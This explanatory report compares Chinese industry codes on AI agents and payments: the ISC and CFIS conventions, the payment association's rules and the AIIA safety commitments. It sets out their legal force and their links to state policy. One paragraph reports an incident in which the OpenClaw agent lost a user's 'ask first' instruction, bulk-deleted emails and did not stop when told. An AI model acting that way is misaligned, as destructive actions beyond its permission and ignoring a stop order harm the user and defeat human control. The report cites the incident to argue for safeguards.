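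The association also writes group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary standards that Chinese associations publish under their own codes, in this case T/ISC. One of them, T/ISC-0011-2021, sets out a method for assessing how well an organisation governs data security. It is relevant to AI companies but not specific to them, and it is unclear how many of the association's standards deal directly with AI.

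In May 2023, the association warned the public about criminals who use AI to fake faces and voices. Police had recently publicised a case in which a fraudster imitated a man's friend on a video call and obtained 4.3 million yuan. The association advised people to confirm a caller's identity through a second channel, for example by ringing the person back, before transferring any money. This advice is sensible and still useful because it does not require people to spot a fake.

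### Legal force and severe risks

None of these documents is legally binding on companies, although a court could consider the two conventions in an unfair competition case. The reports and the warning contain no commitments by companies. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to every company that runs an agent in China, whether or not it has signed the conventions.

The work also has little to do with the most severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. The association's closest involvement is probably the West Bund Dialogue, a Shanghai-based network on AI safety and governance. Its founding document, *西岸对话* (2024), lists the association among the initiators, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. They proposed regular discussions, shared research, public education,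 exchanges with other countries, and duties that grow stricter as the risk increases. However, the document names no dangerous capabilities and sets no tests or limits for models. It is unclear whether the association issued any code of its own on generative AI in those years.

Another industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), has gone further. It published safety commitments in December 2024, and a new version in July 2025 added the prevention of risks from frontier AI, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT led the release of that version and also runs the alliance's secretariat. CAICT therefore helps with codes at both bodies, which may be why the Internet Society of China has kept mostly to consumer services and personal data.

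## How the association's AI work fits with state rules and other pledges

In May 2026 the Chinese government encouraged industry associations to write rules for AI agents. Three bodies have issued conventions on agents since then: the Internet Society of China (ISC) in July, the payment industry's association in August, and the China Federation of Internet Societies (CFIS) in November. The CFIS convention has the clearest link to the government's encouragement. The ISC's convention is probably linked to it too, but the link is undocumented. None of the three conventions changes regulators' power to punish companies.

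### The government's request

The request appears in the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the Agent Opinions). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Agent Opinions are policy rather than law, so a regulator cannot fine a company simply for departing from them.

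Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the opening of Clause 13 as "Encourage industry associations and major enterprises to jointly formulate self-regulatory rules". The clause lists four subjects for these rules: intellectual property, fair competition, how companies govern algorithms, and whether agents' functions comply with requirements.

Clause 14 adds voluntary credit ratings for companies that develop or distribute agents. Industry organisations would run the ratings and act, within the law, against companies that advertise falsely, push users into spending or hide defects. The ISC already promotes credit ratings for internet companies, and its working group on agents has a subgroup on trust assessment, so it is well placed to run these ratings. It does not seem to have started a scheme for agents yet.

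Clause 11 limits how much the government relies on self-regulation. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use agents, and they can require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the government prefers self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry codes. One task can fall into both categories. For example, planning a family holiday is fairly harmless, but financial regulators become involved when the agent pays for the hotel.

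### Whether the July convention responds to it

There is no public evidence that the ISC's convention on personal information cites the Agent Opinions. 凤凰网科技 instead connects it with the 15th five-year plan, the state's plan for 2026 to 2030, and its requirement that AI be safe and controllable. The convention also fits clause 13 poorly, because personal information is not among the clause's four subjects for associations, and the clause mentions privacy only in connection with the platforms' own policies.

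The convention and the Agent Opinions are probably still related. MIIT supervises the ISC and helped issue the Agent Opinions, and its officials attended the convention's launch two months later. The ISC also set up its working group on agents in May. However, getting 31 companies to agree on a text takes time, so the drafting may have begun before the Agent Opinions came out.

### The convention of November 2026

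CFIS's convention, the Convention on AI Agent Development (《智能体发展自律公约》), came out on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技, which relays an announcement by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), describes it as a step to implement the part of the Agent Opinions on industry self-discipline. CAICT and companies drafted it, 20 bodies in all. It has eight measures:

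1. Improve the system of trust for agents.
2. Build infrastructure to connect agents.
3. Make agents from different companies work together better.
4. Strengthen security.
5. Improve governance.
6. Protect users' rights.
7. Speed up the use of agents across industries.
8. Share the technology and its benefits widely.

About half of the measures (2, 3, 7 and 8) are mainly about building the industry. For example, the signatories promise to develop ways for agents to register, describe what they can do and find one another. They also promise cheap development tools and agents that fit into existing production systems, according to 科技日报. Much of this is still a plan. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told the newspaper that connections between agents on different platforms were still in technical trials.

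The security measure is more specific. Signatories are to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and build circuit breakers that stop them when something abnormal happens. They are also to share information about risks and try to ensure that models and plug-ins come from reliable sources. The dangers named include agents that exceed their authority, leak private data or go out of control.

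An incident in February 2026 shows why a circuit breaker can matter. According to 科学网, a Chinese science news site, a company executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its working context and lost this instruction. It began deleting messages in bulk and did not stop promptly when told to, so the executive had to shut down the computer. A breaker outside the agent could have paused it after the first few deletions, even though the agent had lost the instruction.

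The CAC supervises CFIS, much as MIIT supervises the ISC. The convention also closely follows the CAC's programme. On 17 July the CAC proposed a global initiative on mutual trust, connection and interoperability between agents. The text, published by 新华网, calls for an "open, trusted, safe and inclusive" ecosystem. The November convention came out at a forum on the same three themes, and its announcement ends with the same four adjectives.

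The ISC probably did not help draft this convention. 快科技 names 18 of the 20 bodies and the ISC is not among them, although the convention's subject overlaps with the work of the ISC's group on agents. The ISC may have had a smaller role, because 财经网, a business news site, reports that "CFIS and others" organised the work. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba took part in both conventions, and CAICT was involved in both.

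### The payment association's convention

The Payment and Clearing Association of China, which the central bank supervises, issued its Convention on Agent Payment Applications (《智能体支付应用自律公约》) on 24 August. Caixin's *China Pioneers 'Know Your Agent' Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes it as the country's first set of industry guidelines for payments by agents. Agent payments had already spread by then. According to 吴's *智能体支付应用迎来行业自律公约！如何给AI支付立规矩* (2026), Alipay announced in May that it had completed 300 million of them. In July the card network UnionPay said that it and 15 banks were introducing bank cards for agents.

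Some members had asked the association for common rules. *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) notes that the retailer JD.com had meanwhile published its own protocol, with six levels of autonomy modelled on those for self-driving cars. The association instead describes three stages. An agent first assists while a person pays, then pays by itself under preset conditions, and finally does so under much broader ones.

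The convention is far more detailed than what is known of the ISC's:

- **Identity.** Banks already have to know their customers. Members are now to explore a "know your agent" process too, which covers an agent's model, identity, permissions and behaviour, and to sort agents into high, medium and low risk.
- **Authorisation.** Members sign an agreement with the user about what the agent may pay for, and verify the user's identity and intention.
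- **Limits and records.** Members cap transactions. They are also to explore tamper-proof records of the user's authorisation, the model's decision and the payment order, for use in disputes.
- **Choice.** Users can turn agent payments off, and members keep human service and other ways to pay.

If the holiday agent has a budget of 5,000 yuan and tries to spend 8,000, the payment company could block the excess with a limit. Its records could show whether the user had approved a higher amount or the agent had made a mistake. The convention also makes the payment company primarily responsible for the safety of the user's money.

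*防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026) reports that the convention applies to members of the association that offer agent payments. It took effect on the day it was issued, apparently without a separate round of signatures. Only licensed institutions may handle core functions such as accounts and settlement. The convention is easier to enforce than most because the members depend on licences from the central bank, which guided the drafting.

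Before members offer autonomous payments to the public, they must report the service to the association, as 新华网 also notes. They must also evaluate its effectiveness, security and ethics, and prepare human support, emergency procedures and a way to roll the service back. The reports do not mention penalties or whether the association can refuse a launch. Even so, advance reporting lets the association object before customers lose money.

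### The AIIA's safety commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) has a set of commitments for companies that develop AI models. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the first version in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about their safety practices.

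These commitments resemble the voluntary pledges of Western AI companies more closely than the three conventions do. Companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The first version of the AIIA's commitments does not appear to include a similar promise. A company could therefore run the tests, find a serious danger and still release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

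### The four codes compared

| | ISC convention (July 2026) | CFIS convention (November 2026) | Payment convention (August 2026) | AIIA commitments (December 2024, extended July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Two ISC committees | CFIS; CAICT and companies drafted it | Payment and Clearing Association of China | AIIA, whose secretariat is at CAICT |
| Supervising body | MIIT | CAC | People's Bank of China | None known; CAICT is under MIIT |
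| Signatories | 31 companies at launch | 20 founding bodies | Applies to members that offer agent payments | 17 companies at launch |
| Subject | Personal information that agents handle | Trust, connection, security, users' rights and wider use of agents | Payments that agents start or carry out | Safety of AI models and their developers' practices |
| Checks on compliance | None known | Founders accept supervision by industry bodies and the public; no known procedure | Report to the association before launching autonomous payments; no known penalties | Companies promise openness about their practices; no known penalties |
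| Severe risks | None known | Loss of control, in general terms | None; concerned with fraud and financial loss | Safety testing, with frontier risks added in 2025 |

The payment convention has the strongest known check, and the AIIA's commitments cover severe risks in the most detail. None of the four is known to require an independent audit.

### What the law lets associations do

Several binding rules give associations a role, mostly in general language. Under article 10 of the Data Security Law, they are to write codes of conduct and voluntary group standards on data security and to guide their members. Article 5 of the rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022) encourages associations to set up industry standards and systems of self-discipline, and to urge companies to operate lawfully and accept public supervision. Article 5 of the rules on deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated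 or altered media (in force since 2023), does the same. Article 5 of the 2023 measures on generative AI supports cooperation between industry organisations, companies and researchers on innovation, data and risk prevention.

The ISC can therefore write a convention, explain it, receive complaints and criticise a signatory, but it cannot fine a company, order it to withdraw a product or license an AI service. The Administrative Penalty Law allows only state bodies and organisations specifically authorised by a law or regulation to impose penalties, and none of the provisions above authorises an association to penalise AI companies.

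An association also has limited power to represent users. Under article 70 of the Personal Information Protection Law, prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and organisations chosen by the CAC can sue a company that has harmed many people by mishandling their data. The ISC is not a consumer organisation, so it could sue only if the CAC chose it.

Competition law sets another limit. An association that organises its members into a monopoly agreement, for example to fix prices or divide a market, can be fined up to 3 million yuan and lose its registration. This matters for agents because the large platforms compete with one another and control access to their own apps. A shared rule against unsafe agents could protect users, but the platforms could also use it to keep out rivals' agents.

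### What regulators enforce themselves

The state sets and enforces its most important AI rules itself rather than relying on associations. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. According to the CAC, 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024. For serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. The heaviest penalty in the ISC's 2002 pledge, removal from the pledge, is much milder.

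The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. One against the misuse of AI began in April 2025 and targeted, among other things, products that undress people in photographs or clone voices without permission. By the CAC's own count, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products (including apps, mini-programs and agents), removed more than 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content, and dealt with more than 3,700 accounts by 20 June. These figures measure the CAC's activity, not how much abuse remained. The CAC ran another campaign against AI misuse in 2026.

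### Early tests or displays of compliance

These codes can be seen as early tests of future rules, in which companies try out a practice, officials see what works, and the state later adopts the useful parts. Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". Voluntary codes suit that approach because an association can change them faster than a legislature can amend a law.

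Technical standards provide the best evidence for this reading. According to 马 in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, a state standards institute and more than 80 other bodies launched a voluntary initiative on agent protocols at a conference in 2025. Companies joined a pilot that December. In 2026 the national standards authorities issued eight documents on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another. The documents are still guidance, though, and a protocol is easier to test than a promise to respect privacy.

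Payments may follow the same path. Four days after the payment convention came out, Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to establish unified rules and standards for payment agents. Members' reports on autonomous payments could help shape those rules. It is too early to know whether the central bank will make any part of the convention binding.

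On the less flattering reading, codes mainly let companies show the government that they support its policy, and let associations show that they have done what it asked. The announcement of the November convention fits this reading well, since it presents the text as carrying out a government task. The founders also promise to accept supervision, but there is no known procedure for it. The known duties in the ISC's convention largely repeat the law. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have joined the ISC's convention, the November convention and the AIIA's commitments, but there is little public evidence of what they changed as a result.

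A code can serve as both a test and a display of compliance, but a test is only useful if somebody records the results. The payment convention meets that condition at least in part, because members have to report and evaluate autonomous payments before launch. The ISC's convention does not on present evidence, so it looks more like a display of compliance. That could change if the ISC's working group assessed the signatories' agents and published the results, or if MIIT used the convention's terms in a binding rule.
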